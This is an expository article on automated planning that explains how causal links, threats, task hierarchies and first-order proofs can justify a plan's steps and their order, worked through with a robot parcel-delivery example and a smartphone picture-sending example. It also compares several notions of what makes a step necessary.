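# Explaining Symbolic Plans Through Causal Chains and Natural Language

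## What does a symbolic plan contain, and what does its reader need explained?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs compute courses of action. A symbolic planner takes a formal description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and outputs a plan, which is a list or network of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Robots and people both carry out such plans. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, mention fire brigade operations, evacuations and everyday help for elderly people. The people who receive such instructions often know the work themselves and may question a step. Seegebarth and colleagues warn that if the system cannot give a good reason for the step, people may lose trust in the system and, in a critical situation, may disregard it altogether.

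A symbolic plan lists actions and their order in a formal notation, but leaves out what each action is for. Research on plan explanation tries to supply this missing information, either by justifying a single step in terms of what it makes possible or by describing the whole plan in ordinary language. Both approaches rely on a few concepts from planning.

### States, actions and causal links

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as *robot in lobby* or *door locked*. An action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), which are facts that must hold before a robot or person can execute it, and effects eff(*a*), which are facts that it makes true or false. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, write a planning task as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩ of facts F, actions A, an initial state I and goals G. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be executed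 in order from I and that ends in a state containing every fact in G. The same action can occur more than once, so each occurrence counts as a separate plan step.

For example, a robot might have to leave a parcel in a locked office and lock the door again afterwards. The robot and the parcel start in the lobby, and the key is in a cabinet. The goal is two facts, *parcel in office* and *door locked*. A planner might return nine steps: take parcel, go to cabinet, take key, go to door, unlock, enter, put down parcel, leave, lock.

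The steps' preconditions and effects connect the key with the parcel, but that list doesn't show the connection. A causal link records one piece of it as a triple ⟨producer, fact, consumer⟩. The producer is a step that makes the fact true, the consumer is a later step that needs the fact as a precondition, and no step in between makes the fact false. Planners usually add a dummy step at each end of the plan. *Start* has the initial state as its effects and *Goal* has the goal facts as its preconditions, so a link can begin in the initial state or end in the goal.

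| Step | Preconditions, with the producer of each | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | robot in lobby; parcel in lobby; key in cabinet; door locked | none |
| 1 Take parcel | robot in lobby (Start); parcel in lobby (Start) | robot has parcel | parcel in lobby |
| 2 Go to cabinet | robot in lobby (Start) | robot at cabinet | robot in lobby |
| 3 Take key | robot at cabinet (2); key in cabinet (Start) | robot has key | key in cabinet |
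| 4 Go to door | robot at cabinet (2) | robot at door | robot at cabinet |
| 5 Unlock | robot at door (4); robot has key (3); door locked (Start) | door unlocked | door locked |
| 6 Enter | robot at door (4); door unlocked (5) | robot in office | robot at door |
| 7 Put down parcel | robot in office (6); robot has parcel (1) | parcel in office | robot has parcel |
| 8 Leave | robot in office (6); door unlocked (5) | robot at door | robot in office |
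| 9 Lock | robot at door (8); robot has key (3); door unlocked (5) | door locked | door unlocked |
| Goal | parcel in office (7); door locked (9) | none | none |

The second column has twenty entries, each a causal link. For example, "Robot has key (3)" in the row for step 9 stands for ⟨take key, robot has key, lock⟩.

A causal chain is a sequence of connected links from a step to the goal. Only one chain starts with taking the parcel. Once the robot has the parcel, it can put it down, which fulfils a goal. Five chains start with taking the key. The longest runs through unlocking, entering, leaving and locking, while the shortest goes directly from taking the key to locking the door.

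### Threats and the order of steps

A producer has to come before its consumer, so the links settle much of the order, but not all of it. No link connects taking the parcel with going to the cabinet, yet the robot cannot swap the two, because going to the cabinet makes *robot in lobby* false and taking the parcel depends on that fact. Planning researchers call this a threat. *User-Centered Planning*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, defines a step as threatening a causal link if it has an effect that negates the linked fact and the ordering constraints allow it to fall between the producer and the consumer. Moving the step before the producer or after the consumer removes the threat. Here the producer is Start, and nothing can come before Start, so going to the cabinet has to wait until the robot has taken the parcel. For similar reasons, the robot takes the key before it goes to the door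 and puts the parcel down before it leaves.

In the parcel plan, links and threats together allow only one order of steps, but many plans are less constrained. If the robot also had to switch on a lamp in the office, it could do so before or after putting down the parcel, and a planner could leave that order unspecified. A plan that fixes only some of the orderings between its steps is partially ordered. According to Seegebarth and colleagues, such a plan solves a problem if every precondition of every step has a causal link and the ordering constraints rule out every threat. Any complete sequence of the steps that respects the constraints will then run from the initial state and reach the goal.

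### Where causal links came from

Researchers first kept records of this kind to build plans and to supervise their execution. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) stored a mobile robot's plans in what they called triangle tables. Each step has a column that lists the facts it adds, repeated row by row for as long as later steps leave them true. Each step also has a row, with marks on the facts that its preconditions rely on. A marked fact in one step's row and an earlier step's column is effectively a causal link, though the paper does not use that term.

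The program supervising the robot used the table to work out which remaining part of the plan could still be executed in the current state of the world. In an imaginary example from Fikes and colleagues, the robot fails to push a box to a window because another box is already there. The supervisor determines that the other box will serve the same purpose and continues with the plan.

*Project Planning Using a Hierarchic Non-Linear Planner* (Tate, 1976) describes NONLIN, a planner that built up a similar record during planning. NONLIN produced project networks for jobs such as building a house. Its "goal structure" listed each condition a step needed and the point in the plan that achieved it. For example, one entry recorded that the scaffolding was erected at step 4 because step 6 required it. NONLIN used these entries to direct its search. Tate also thought them valuable for monitoring execution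 and repairing a plan after a failure, and remarked that the same information would be hard to extract from the detail of the plan.

Seven years later Tate (1983), in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*, ranked goal structure among the system's most important contributions, but conceded that the tables of the early seventies had already held most of the information it needed. He showed why the record mattered by comparing NONLIN with NOAH, the planner that inspired it. NOAH treated all the effects of an action as important, so it tried to repair conflicts over facts that no step would ever use, and therefore failed on many problems that had solutions. NONLIN protected only the facts that some step relied on. In the parcel plan, taking the key means that the cabinet no longer contains it. No later step needs the key to be in the cabinet, so no link carries that fact past step 3, and a planner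 that works with links can ignore this side effect.

*Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) later presented a simple algorithm based on Tate's procedure. The algorithm is sound (the plans it returns work) and complete (it can find a plan if one exists), and it never examines the same partial plan twice.

### Recovering the links from a finished plan

A planner of this family has its causal links ready when it finishes. Many other planners search differently and output only a sequence of actions. One is Fast Downward, which Lindner and Olz used in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* to plan for a robot that explains itself. For such a plan, a program has to work out the links afterwards. Despite Tate's remark, this is easy once the order of the steps is fixed.

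Lindner and Olz give a procedure for finding where each precondition comes from, including the goal facts. It searches backwards through the plan from the step that needs the fact. The first step it finds with that fact among its effects is the producer. If there is no such step, the fact comes from the initial state.

For example, locking the door in step 9 requires three facts. The search for *robot at door* stops at step 8, because leaving the office puts the robot at the door. Step 4 also brought the robot there, but entering the office undid that, and the search never reaches step 4. The search for *door unlocked* goes back to step 5, and the search for *robot has key* goes back to step 3.

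The goal *door locked* is a useful check on the method because the door starts locked, is unlocked in step 5, and is locked again in step 9. The backward search finds step 9 first and correctly attributes the goal to it. Someone who looked only at the initial state and the goal might conclude that this part of the goal needs no work.

In a valid plan, no step between the producer and the consumer can undo the fact unless a later step restores it in time. Otherwise the consumer would lack a precondition and the plan would fail at that point. Borrajo and Veloso rely on this to find all the links in a single backward pass. Their algorithm starts with the goals as its list of pending facts. At each step, from the last to the first, it turns every pending fact that the step achieves into a link, removes that fact from the list and adds the step's preconditions. Any facts left at the end must come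 from the initial state.

The search takes little computation. The parcel plan has twenty preconditions and goals to look up, with at most nine steps to search for each, and Lindner and Olz note that the time generally grows only polynomially.

But this result is not always the only possible one. If the robot had also picked up a spare key, two steps would have made *robot has key* true, and either could be the producer. The search would choose the later step only because of its position. Tate recalls that NONLIN handled the same ambiguity by recording several possible contributors and choosing among them only when a conflict required it, but no such conflict arises when a program is explaining a plan.

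### Abstract tasks and hybrid planning

Causal links connect steps at one level of detail. People also group steps under larger activities, and some planners do the same. An abstract task is a high-level activity that nobody can execute directly, and a method is a predefined way of replacing it with more concrete steps. In Tate's house-building domain, decorating breaks down into six actions: fastening plaster board, pouring the basement floor, laying the finished flooring, finishing the carpentry, sanding and varnishing the floors, and painting. The method only partly fixes their order. Painting must come before the sanding and varnishing, but it can come before or after the flooring is laid. For the robot, "fetch key" could be an abstract task whose method is to go to the cabinet and take the key.

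Hybrid planning, in the sense that Seegebarth and colleagues and Bercher and colleagues give the term, combines such decomposition with causal links. Abstract tasks get preconditions and effects of their own, so that "fetch key" would have the effect *robot has key* and could be the producer of a link before the planner has decided how to fetch it. The planner may also insert tasks that no method calls for, if a precondition would otherwise remain open. In the finished plan every abstract task has given way to executable steps. (The word has a second use. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that mix discrete and continuous change, which is a different subject.)

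The hierarchy is a second source of reasons for explanations. For example, the robot goes to the cabinet because that is part of fetching the key. Unlike causal links, this reason can't be derived from the finished sequence and the action descriptions. Seegebarth and colleagues point out that the solution plan does not represent its decompositions explicitly, and that the explanation system has to reconstruct them from knowledge of how the planner arrived at the plan. The planning history therefore has to be kept.

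### Two jobs for an explanation

One reader of the parcel plan may want to know why the robot goes to the cabinet when it is already holding the parcel, while another may want to know what the robot is going to do. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* similarly distinguishes local questions, which are "why" questions about a particular part of a plan, from global questions, which are "how" or "what" questions about the whole plan.

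Explaining why a step is in a plan is useful mainly because the step and its purpose can be far apart. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) grants that the connection is often obvious, as when someone gets a key and later opens a door, but gives an example from an electricity network where it isn't. Early in the afternoon, the planner reverses the current through a transformer to keep the supply within thermal limits during the evening peak. It has to do this while the load is light, because by evening the load is too heavy for the network to change its configuration. An operator watching the afternoon's actions sees no reason for the switch until a causal chain connects it to the evening's supply. The parcel plan has a smaller gap of the same kind, with five steps between taking the key and locking the door.

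A causal chain is a poor answer to another reading of the question "why did you do that?" Fox and colleagues discuss a short plan for two planetary rovers in which one of them, Rover0, takes a rock sample. Asked why, a program could reply that Rover0 can then transmit the data, which is true but which the user can already see from the plan. The user probably wants to know why the other rover did not take the sample. Fox and colleagues therefore remove Rover0's sampling action from the available actions and plan again. The new plan takes about 63 time units, compared with 53 for the original. They find this explanation only partly satisfying, because the real reason lies in the problem itself. Rover0 cannot reach the site of the soil sample and does not carry the camera needed for the picture, so sampling the rock is the only job it can do.

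They therefore distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner decided as it did. Causal links help readers make sense of a plan by showing what a step contributes, but they contain no information about the other plans that the planner could have produced.

Presenting the whole plan also means choosing the order of the steps and how much detail to give. If the plan is partially ordered, a program that announces one step at a time must first put the steps in sequence. Bercher and colleagues, whose system guides people through wiring a home theatre, want that sequence to match what the user expects. They suggest keeping steps together if they belong to the same abstract task or are connected by a causal link. Reciting all twenty links of the parcel plan would take twenty clauses, nine of them about the robot's location. "The robot fetches the key, puts the parcel in the office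 and locks up" is enough for a bystander, but someone who has to do the job by hand would also need to know where the key is.

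## How can a program prove why a step is in the plan and why it comes when it does?

Seegebarth and colleagues treat an explanation as a proof. Their program translates a finished plan, and the record of how the planner built it, into first-order logic, a standard logic for describing objects and their relations with phrases such as "for every" and "there is". When a user asks why a step is in the plan, or why it comes before another, the program searches for a proof that the step is necessary or a proof of that order. Seegebarth and colleagues call such a proof a raw explanation and leave converting it into text, speech or pictures to later work.

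The axioms come from the conditions a plan must meet to count as a solution. Every precondition needs a causal link, no threat may remain, and every abstract task must be replaced by executable steps. A planner of this kind adds something to a plan only to meet one of these conditions, so each condition corresponds to a type of reason.

### The plan as a set of formulas

The paper's example is a plan from a smartphone assistant. The user wants to send someone a picture from the phone's album, and the planner has broken down two abstract tasks, "display picture" and "send picture", into five executable steps.

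| Executable step | Fact it provides, and for what | Part of |
|---|---|---|
| Enter album | *in album mode*, for selecting the picture | display picture |
| Select picture | *picture selected*, for pressing "send by e-mail" | display picture |
| Press "send by e-mail" | *picture attached*, for the goal | send picture |
| Choose recipient | *recipient set*, for pressing "send" | send picture |
| Press "send" | *e-mail sent*, for the goal | send picture |

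The program writes each causal link as a causal relation CR(s, p, s′), meaning that step s establishes the fact p for step s′. An example is CR(enter album, *in album mode*, select picture). If p is a goal, *goal* replaces s′.

A decomposition relation DR(s, m, s′) means that step s entered the plan when the planner used method m to replace the abstract step s′. For example, the step of entering the album came from a method for displaying pictures via the album. The program gets these relations from the planning history. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a tool based on the paper, therefore takes as input both a solution found by the group's planner, PANDA, and the sequence of modifications that led to it.

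The user's problem can itself contain tasks. Here, "send picture" is in the plan from the start because the user set it as a task. To handle such steps like all the others, the program treats them as parts of an invisible, artificial step called *top*, which the artificial method m_top breaks down.

The last type of formula, Nec(s), means that step s is necessary. The program starts with no formulas of this type and must derive each one.

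### Four axioms and a proof

The axioms have numbers in the paper, but names make the proofs easier to follow.

| Axiom | Formula | A step is necessary if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | ∀s [∃g CR(s, g, goal) ⇒ Nec(s)] | it establishes a goal fact |
| Support | ∀s [∃s′, p (CR(s, p, s′) ∧ Nec(s′)) ⇒ Nec(s)] | it establishes a precondition of a necessary step |
| Task | ∀s [DR(s, m_top, top) ⇒ Nec(s)] | the problem itself contains it |
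| Part | ∀s [∃s′, m (DR(s, m, s′) ∧ Nec(s′)) ⇒ Nec(s)] | it entered the plan as part of a necessary abstract step |

The goal and task axioms end a chain of reasons because they justify a step directly from the problem. The support and part axioms justify a step through another step, which must itself be necessary. Suppose the robot with the parcel also fetched a torch to light up the cabinet, although nothing in the plan required light. Fetching the torch would support lighting the cabinet, but no axiom would justify lighting the cabinet, so none would justify fetching the torch.

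All four axioms have the form "if this holds, then s is necessary". The program therefore gets by with a single rule of inference, modus ponens, which allows it to conclude B from A and "if A, then B". Here is the proof that entering the album is necessary:

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nec(enter album) | support axiom, lines 2 and 3 |
| 2 | CR(enter album, *in album mode*, select picture) | plan |
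| 3 | Nec(select picture) | support axiom, lines 4 and 5 |
| 4 | CR(select picture, *picture selected*, press "send by e-mail") | plan |
| 5 | Nec(press "send by e-mail") | part axiom, lines 6 and 7 |
| 6 | DR(press "send by e-mail", send by e-mail method, send picture) | planning history |
| 7 | Nec(send picture) | task axiom, line 8 |
| 8 | DR(send picture, m_top, top) | problem |

The proof reads from the bottom up. "Send picture" belongs to the problem (line 8), so the task axiom makes it necessary (line 7). The planner chose to carry it out by e-mail, which added the step of pressing "send by e-mail" (line 6), and the part axiom makes that step necessary (line 5). The button works only if the user has selected a picture. The "select picture" step meets that condition (line 4), so the support axiom makes it necessary (line 3). Selecting a picture requires album mode, which entering the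 album provides (line 2), so the support axiom makes entering the album necessary (line 1).

The same lines, read from the top, answer the user's question. You enter the album to select a picture, you select it so that you can press "send by e-mail", and you press that button as part of sending the picture, which is what you wanted to do. The proof switches from causal links to the task hierarchy at line 5, but it could have continued with causal links. Pressing "send by e-mail" also attaches the picture, and the picture being attached is a goal fact, so the goal axiom would have justified the step immediately.

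The parcel plan has no abstract tasks, and its proofs use only the goal and support axioms. Locking the door is necessary because it establishes the goal *door locked*. Taking the key is also necessary because it establishes *robot has key*, which locking the door requires.

Bercher and colleagues later simplified the system slightly by counting the goal itself as a necessary step, which makes the goal axiom a special case of the support axiom. In first-order logic generally, no program can determine in every case whether a proof exists. In their view, this problem does not arise here because all the axioms are Horn formulas, which are rules with any number of conditions and at most one conclusion. For such rules a program can use SLD-resolution, the technique behind the programming language Prolog, which starts with the claim and works backwards through the rules. But the Horn form alone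 isn't enough, because Horn rules that build ever larger expressions can encode any computation. The problem is avoided here also because a plan has only finitely many steps, facts and methods for the rules to combine.

Bercher and colleagues explain that these proofs show a step is "necessary" only in the sense that it has a purpose in the plan at hand, and that another solution might do without it. Determining whether a step is a landmark, meaning that it occurs in every solution, is in general as hard as planning itself. The four axioms also don't establish whether this particular plan would still work without the step.

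### Giving reasons at a higher level

The causal links in a finished plan connect only executable steps, and Seegebarth and colleagues saw two drawbacks in this. First, a hybrid planner may insert an abstract step to establish a precondition, just as it may insert an executable one. If it added "display picture" because sending requires a selected picture, that step would be neither in the original problem nor part of another task, and it would have no causal link of its own, so a proof that reached it could go no further. Second, task hierarchies usually have only a few levels, so explanations that rely on them alone tend to be too short to tell the user much.

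Their solution is to let abstract steps inherit causal relations from their parts. "Send picture" inherits the precondition *picture selected* from pressing "send by e-mail", and the effect *e-mail sent* from pressing "send". It should not inherit the precondition *recipient set*, because another of its own parts takes care of that. Two axioms carry out the inheritance:

- DR(s″, m, s′) ∧ CR(s, p, s″) ⇒ CR(s, p, s′). If s provides a fact for one part of s′, it provides that fact for s′.
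- DR(s″, m, s) ∧ CR(s″, p, s′) ⇒ CR(s, p, s′). If one part of s provides a fact for s′, then s provides that fact for s′.

Selecting the picture provides the fact *picture selected* for pressing "send by e-mail". Since selecting is part of "display picture", the program can conclude that "display picture" provides this fact for pressing the button. Since pressing the button is part of "send picture", it can then conclude that "display picture" provides the fact for "send picture". The program can therefore explain, without mentioning buttons, that you display the picture so that you can send it.

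As published, the two axioms do not exclude internal links. Choosing the recipient provides *recipient set* for pressing "send", and both steps are parts of "send picture". The axioms therefore imply that "send picture" provides *recipient set* for one of its own parts, and hence for itself. A search that followed this relation would loop, so an implementation must also check that the other step lies outside the abstract task.

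Inheritance also presupposes that the preconditions and effects declared for an abstract task match what its parts do. In *More than a Name?*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues survey the rules proposed for this. In their example, moving an object consists of picking it up and placing it somewhere else. Picking it up requires the object to be at its old location, so moving it does too. Picking it up also results in someone holding it, which placing requires, but the description of moving does not mention holding. Under the weakest of the rules, every precondition of the abstract task must also be a precondition of some part, with no other part providing it, and every effect must be an effect of some part. The effects of an abstract task may therefore never all hold at the same time under this rule, whereas all the effects of an executable action hold immediately after it.

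With inherited links, the program can prove that "send picture" is necessary because it achieves the goal *e-mail sent*, or because it achieves the goal *picture attached*. Seegebarth and colleagues consider both explanations sound but unreasonable, because nobody sends a picture in order to have it attached to an e-mail. The user wants another person to receive the picture, and e-mail is only one way of arranging that. They therefore add an abstract fact, which the author of the planning model defines by listing the ways of bringing it about:

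*picture transferred* ⇔ (*picture attached* ∧ *e-mail sent*) ∨ (*picture printed* ∧ *fax sent*) ∨ (*picture attached* ∧ *MMS sent*)

In *From Abstract Crisis to Concrete Relief*, Biundo and Schattenberg had earlier written such definitions for a planner that organises disaster relief during a flood. In their model, a unit is at a location if, for example, it is a vehicle standing on a road there, it is an aircraft in the air above the location, or it holds a container that is there. Their planner can use the definition to find concrete ways of meeting an abstract need. An explanation program uses it in the opposite direction, to derive the abstract fact from concrete ones.

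The program has already derived from the inheritance axioms that "send picture" provides *picture attached* and *e-mail sent* for the goal. Another axiom merges two causal relations that share a producer and a consumer, which here gives a single relation whose fact is "*picture attached* and *e-mail sent*". This fact matches the first alternative in the definition, so the program may replace it with *picture transferred*. The merger works only because "send picture" produces both facts. No single executable step does, since one button attaches the picture and another sends the e-mail, so the program had to move up to the abstract task before it could reach the abstract goal.

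Seegebarth and colleagues admit that the outcome is trivial: the user needs to send the picture because the goal is to transfer it. They expect more benefit in large plans. In a plan with hundreds of steps, an explanation at the lowest level can include dozens of causal links.

### Why one step comes before another

This system treats executable steps as instantaneous, but an abstract step lasts from the first of its parts to the last, so "A comes before B" can mean several things. The program therefore gives every step s a start s⁻ and an end s⁺, which coincide if the step is executable. An abstract step starts no later than any of its parts and ends no earlier than any of them. A question about order then concerns two of these points, such as the end of one step and the start of another.

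A causal link between two executable steps explains why the producer is in the plan and why it comes before the consumer, since the producer must finish before the consumer starts. This order doesn't always hold when a step is abstract. In a variant of the picture plan, the user opens the album, finds no suitable picture, switches to the camera, takes a picture and then selects it. Opening the album and selecting the picture belong to "display picture", while switching to the camera and taking the picture belong to "obtain picture". Taking the picture provides the fact *have picture* for selecting it, and "display picture" inherits this link as the consumer. The link shows only that the user takes the picture before "display picture" ends, because "display picture" started when the user opened the album.

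Seegebarth and colleagues therefore draw a different conclusion from a causal relation depending on the kinds of steps involved:

| Producer | Consumer | What the causal relation implies |
|---|---|---|
| executable | executable | The producer ends before the consumer starts. |
| executable | abstract | The producer ends before the consumer ends. |
| abstract | executable | The producer starts before the consumer starts. |
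| abstract | abstract | The producer starts before the consumer ends. |

The parcel plan would contain the same kind of overlap if taking the parcel and putting it down were parts of a task "deliver parcel". That task would run from step 1 to step 7, and the robot would fetch the key in between. Bercher and colleagues point out that a stricter rule would also delay steps unnecessarily in the example of moving an object. Another step may need the old location to be free, which it is as soon as someone has picked up the object. Under the stricter rule, a causal link from "move" would make that step wait until the object had reached its new place.

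The paper combines these conclusions to prove that the user finishes entering the album before they finish sending the picture. Entering the album provides album mode for selecting the picture, and both steps are executable, so entering ends before selecting starts. Selecting starts and ends at the same instant. Selecting also provides *picture selected* for pressing "send by e-mail", and "send picture" inherits this link. Selecting therefore ends before "send picture" ends, and so does entering the album.

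To prove that something happens before an abstract step starts, the program has to show that it happens before each of the step's parts starts. In the camera variant, the user enters the album before switching to the camera and before taking the picture, and therefore before "obtain picture" starts. A single causal link is not enough to prove this, and the program needs a complete list of the parts. The axiom is not a Horn formula because one of its conditions begins with "for every part", but a program can replace that condition with a separate one for each part.

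### Orders that exist only to prevent interference

Steps 7 and 8 of the parcel plan are putting down the parcel and leaving the office. No causal link joins them, since leaving requires nothing that putting down the parcel provides. But the robot cannot leave first, because it has to be in the office to put the parcel down there. Leaving would undo this condition, which entering the office made true. In the theory's terms, leaving threatens the causal link ⟨enter, *robot in office*, put down parcel⟩.

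A planner can remove a threat by placing the threatening step before the producer, which Seegebarth and colleagues call demotion, or after the consumer, which they call promotion. Demotion is impossible here because the robot cannot leave the office before entering it, so it has to leave after putting down the parcel. Of the eight pairs of neighbouring steps in the parcel plan, five have a causal link between them, and the other three are ordered only because of threats.

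A program that looked only at causal links and decompositions would have no answer if someone asked about these three. Seegebarth and colleagues therefore record the orderings that the planner added only to remove a threat. Dem(t, s) means that the threatening step t must come before the producer s, and Pro(t, s′) means that it must come after the consumer s′. One more axiom turns these records into orderings between executable steps:

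[Dem(s, s′) ∨ Pro(s′, s)] ⇒ s⁺ < s′⁻

For the parcel, the record is Pro(leave, put down parcel), and it follows from the axiom that putting down the parcel ends before leaving starts. The proof is one line long and not very informative, because the record contains the two steps but not the fact that their order protects. To tell the user that the robot would no longer be in the office if it left first, a program would have to look up the link that leaving threatens.

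Noor and Siddiqui (2024), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, use a notation that keeps the fact behind each ordering. They want to make the order of a plan's steps more flexible, so they need to know why each ordering is there. They label it with one or more of three reasons, each tied to a particular fact. Producer-consumer means the earlier step provides a fact for the later one, as in a causal link. Consumer-deleter means the earlier step needs a fact that the later one makes false, which is why the robot puts down the parcel before it leaves. Deleter-producer means the earlier step makes false a fact that the later one provides for some other step or for the goal.

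An ordering can have more than one label. The robot has to enter the office before leaving it because entering provides *robot in office*, which leaving requires. Independently of that, entering makes *robot at door* false, and leaving restores it so that the robot can lock up. Seegebarth and colleagues' threat records would omit this second reason, since they cover only orderings that have no other justification. (Anyone comparing the two papers should know that Noor and Siddiqui use "promotion" and "demotion" the other way round.)

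A planner can also save its reasons as it plans. Hanks and Weld, in *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, describe a planner that modifies old plans to solve new problems. Whenever it adds an ordering or another constraint, it stores the purpose (to add a step, to establish a precondition or to protect a link) and a pointer to the step, link or threat concerned. The planner needs these records to determine which decisions it can undo. An explanation program could use them to answer questions about order without having to reconstruct the reasons.

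Threats are harder to identify between abstract steps. The conditions for a solution do not cover threats at this level, so Seegebarth and colleagues let abstract steps inherit promotions and demotions from their parts, as they do with causal relations. Biundo and Schattenberg note that two abstract tasks that appear to conflict may be compatible once the planner has broken them down, because their executable steps can overlap without harm.

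Methods can also determine the order of steps. If a method for decorating a house puts painting before varnishing the floor, Bercher and colleagues regard that order as necessary whenever the decorating itself is necessary. Other orders have no such reason. The robot could switch on the office lamp before or after putting down the parcel, so there is no proof that the lamp must come first. If the user asks why it does, Bercher and colleagues suggest answering honestly that the system chose this order because it seemed natural, and that the user is free to change it.

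### How many explanations there are, and how long they take

Finding one explanation for a step is easy, because the planner added nearly every step either as part of an abstract task or as the producer of a causal link. A program can therefore start at any step, follow any reason for it, and reach the goal or the original problem without backtracking. The difficulty is that there are usually many such routes.

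Seegebarth and colleagues measured this with a prototype on a larger plan from the smartphone domain, which had 26 executable steps and 21 abstract steps that the planner had broken down. The program had two seconds per step on an ordinary desktop computer to generate as many different explanations as it could. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, with an average of 961. For 37 of the 47 steps, it found every explanation within the limit, taking about 0.16 to 1.5 seconds. It ran out of time on the other ten, including the step with 8,147 explanations, so the true maximum and average are higher.

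A few steps account for most of the explanations. Six steps had exactly one explanation, and half of all steps had 58 or fewer. Seegebarth and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to a step's position in the plan. A step near the beginning is far from the goal, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with distance because many steps in between provide facts for several others. The parcel plan shows the same pattern on a small scale. Locking the door has one causal chain to the goal, entering the office has two, unlocking the door has four and taking the key has five. Going to the cabinet, the second step of the plan, has eleven.

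These times support the claim that a program can produce explanations while the user waits. The domain was fairly demanding, with more than 130 kinds of task and a deep hierarchy, but the experiment covered only one plan. It measured how many explanations the program produced and how quickly, and no users read them. Seegebarth and colleagues conclude that a system will need some measure of quality to choose among so many explanations.

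### What "provably correct" covers

Seegebarth and colleagues call their explanations provably correct with respect to the planning system. If the planner is sound, meaning its plans solve the problems it is given, then every explanation is valid. The program cannot cite a causal link that is not in the plan or attribute a step to a task it did not come from.

This guarantee applies only to the planner's model of the world. Suppose the office door locks itself when it closes, but the person who wrote the model did not know this. The program will still produce a valid proof that the robot has to lock the door, even though the step is pointless.

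The world can also stop matching the model while someone is carrying out the plan. In *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, Bercher, Biundo and colleagues give the example of a user who is connecting a home theatre and plugs in a cable that turns out to be broken. In the model, the cable now connects two devices, so any explanation that relies on this connection is wrong about the actual setup even though it is correct for the model.

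Their system tries to catch such cases by comparing the expected state with the reported one after each step. If they differ, it checks the links whose producer the user has already carried out and whose consumer is still to come. If one of these links depends on the changed fact, the system makes a new plan, and later explanations refer to that plan. But the prototype had no sensors to detect the state of the cables and relied on what users told it. If the user did not notice the fault, the system would keep giving the old explanation.

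The guarantee also applies only to the complete proof. Seegebarth and colleagues consider leaving out lines that would bore or confuse a particular user, but acknowledge that this technically destroys the explanation's correctness, even if the user can fill the gap from their own knowledge. A complete, correct proof may also give an odd reason. In the parcel plan, unlocking the door provides *door unlocked*, which locking the door requires. The program can therefore prove from the axioms that unlocking is necessary because it makes locking possible. Lindner and Olz criticise this kind of explanation as counter-intuitive.

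## Does a causal chain to the goal show that the step is needed?

Seegebarth and colleagues describe a step as "necessary" if removing it would make the plan impossible to execute. Their axioms don't test for this, and a step can have a chain of reasons leading to the goal even though the plan works just as well without it.

Someone who calls a step "needed" could be making any of four claims:

- A causal chain leads from the step to the goal.
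- The plan fails if the robot skips this step alone.
- The plan fails if the robot skips this step, whatever else it skips as well.
- Every plan that solves the problem contains the step, which makes it a landmark.

### A detour and a spare key

Suppose the robot takes the key, walks back to the lobby, returns to the cabinet and continues as before. The return trip makes *robot at cabinet* true, which the robot needs in order to go to the door. The walk to the lobby makes *robot in lobby* true, which the return trip requires. Both steps therefore have a causal chain to the goal. The robot can't skip either one alone, because it would be in the wrong place for the next step. But it can skip both, which leaves the original nine steps.

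Suppose instead that a spare key hangs beside the door, and the robot takes it after leaving the office, just before locking the door. A backward search from locking finds this step first and records it as the producer of *robot has key*. Taking the spare key therefore has a causal chain to the goal *door locked*, although the robot still has the first key and could lock the door with that.

The description by Seegebarth and colleagues is literally true of each half of the detour, but false of the spare key. One could defend it because a plan in their formalism includes its causal links. Deleting the spare-key step also deletes its link, which leaves locking with an unsupported precondition until the program links it to the first key. But the robot can execute the remaining steps unchanged without that new link.

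The spare key also shows why a step can be indispensable to one plan without being a landmark. In this plan, the robot can't skip taking the first key, because it has to unlock the door before it picks up the spare. In a different plan, it could walk past the cabinet without taking the first key, pick up the spare at the door and use it to both unlock and lock the door.

| Claim | Walk to lobby (detour) | Take spare key | Take first key, with a spare by the door | Put down parcel |
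|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a chain to the goal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The plan fails without this step alone | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The plan fails without it, whatever else the robot skips | no | no | yes | yes |
| Every plan contains it | no | no | no | yes |

The last column assumes that the robot has no other way of getting the parcel into the office.

A step can also have no causal chain to the goal and still be impossible to skip on its own. In the earlier example, fetching the torch has no chain to the goal, but if the robot skipped only that step, it would have no torch when it had to light the cabinet.

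### Four notions of a justified plan

Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, give several definitions of a plan without useless steps, most of which they had published the year before. They wanted to improve the output of planners that don't search for the best plan, and to reuse old plans. If a plan achieves two goals and someone later wants only one of them, some of its steps may be useless.

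In the table, *n* is the number of steps, and *P* and *E* are the total numbers of preconditions and effects in the plan.

| The plan is ... | if ... | Time to reduce a plan to this form |
|---|---|---|
| backward justified | every step establishes a fact for the goal or for another backward-justified step | O(E·n²) |
| well-justified | nobody can remove any single step | O(P·n⁴) |
| greedily justified | removing a step, and then every step that can no longer run, always loses the goal | O((P+E)·n²) if the order is fixed |
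| perfectly justified | nobody can remove any group of steps | NP-hard |

Backward justification tests whether a step has a causal chain to the goal. Fink and Yang illustrate its weakness with a plan in which hot water is poured into a cup and the cup is then put in a microwave. Microwaving is the last step that makes the water hot, so it counts as justified even though the water was already hot. The spare key is the same kind of case.

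In another of their examples, the plan is to boil cold water on a stove, pour it into a cup and put the cup in the microwave. You can skip the stove or the microwave, but not both. A program that tests each step separately could correctly report to one user that the stove is unnecessary and to another that the microwave is, but anyone who skipped both would end up with cold water.

Well-justification rules out such plans, but still allows the detour. In Fink and Yang's version, the plan fills a cup with water, empties it, fills it again and heats it. Only perfect justification always excludes redundant groups of steps, but finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, even if the order of the steps is fixed. A plan with *n* steps has 2ⁿ possible selections of steps, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

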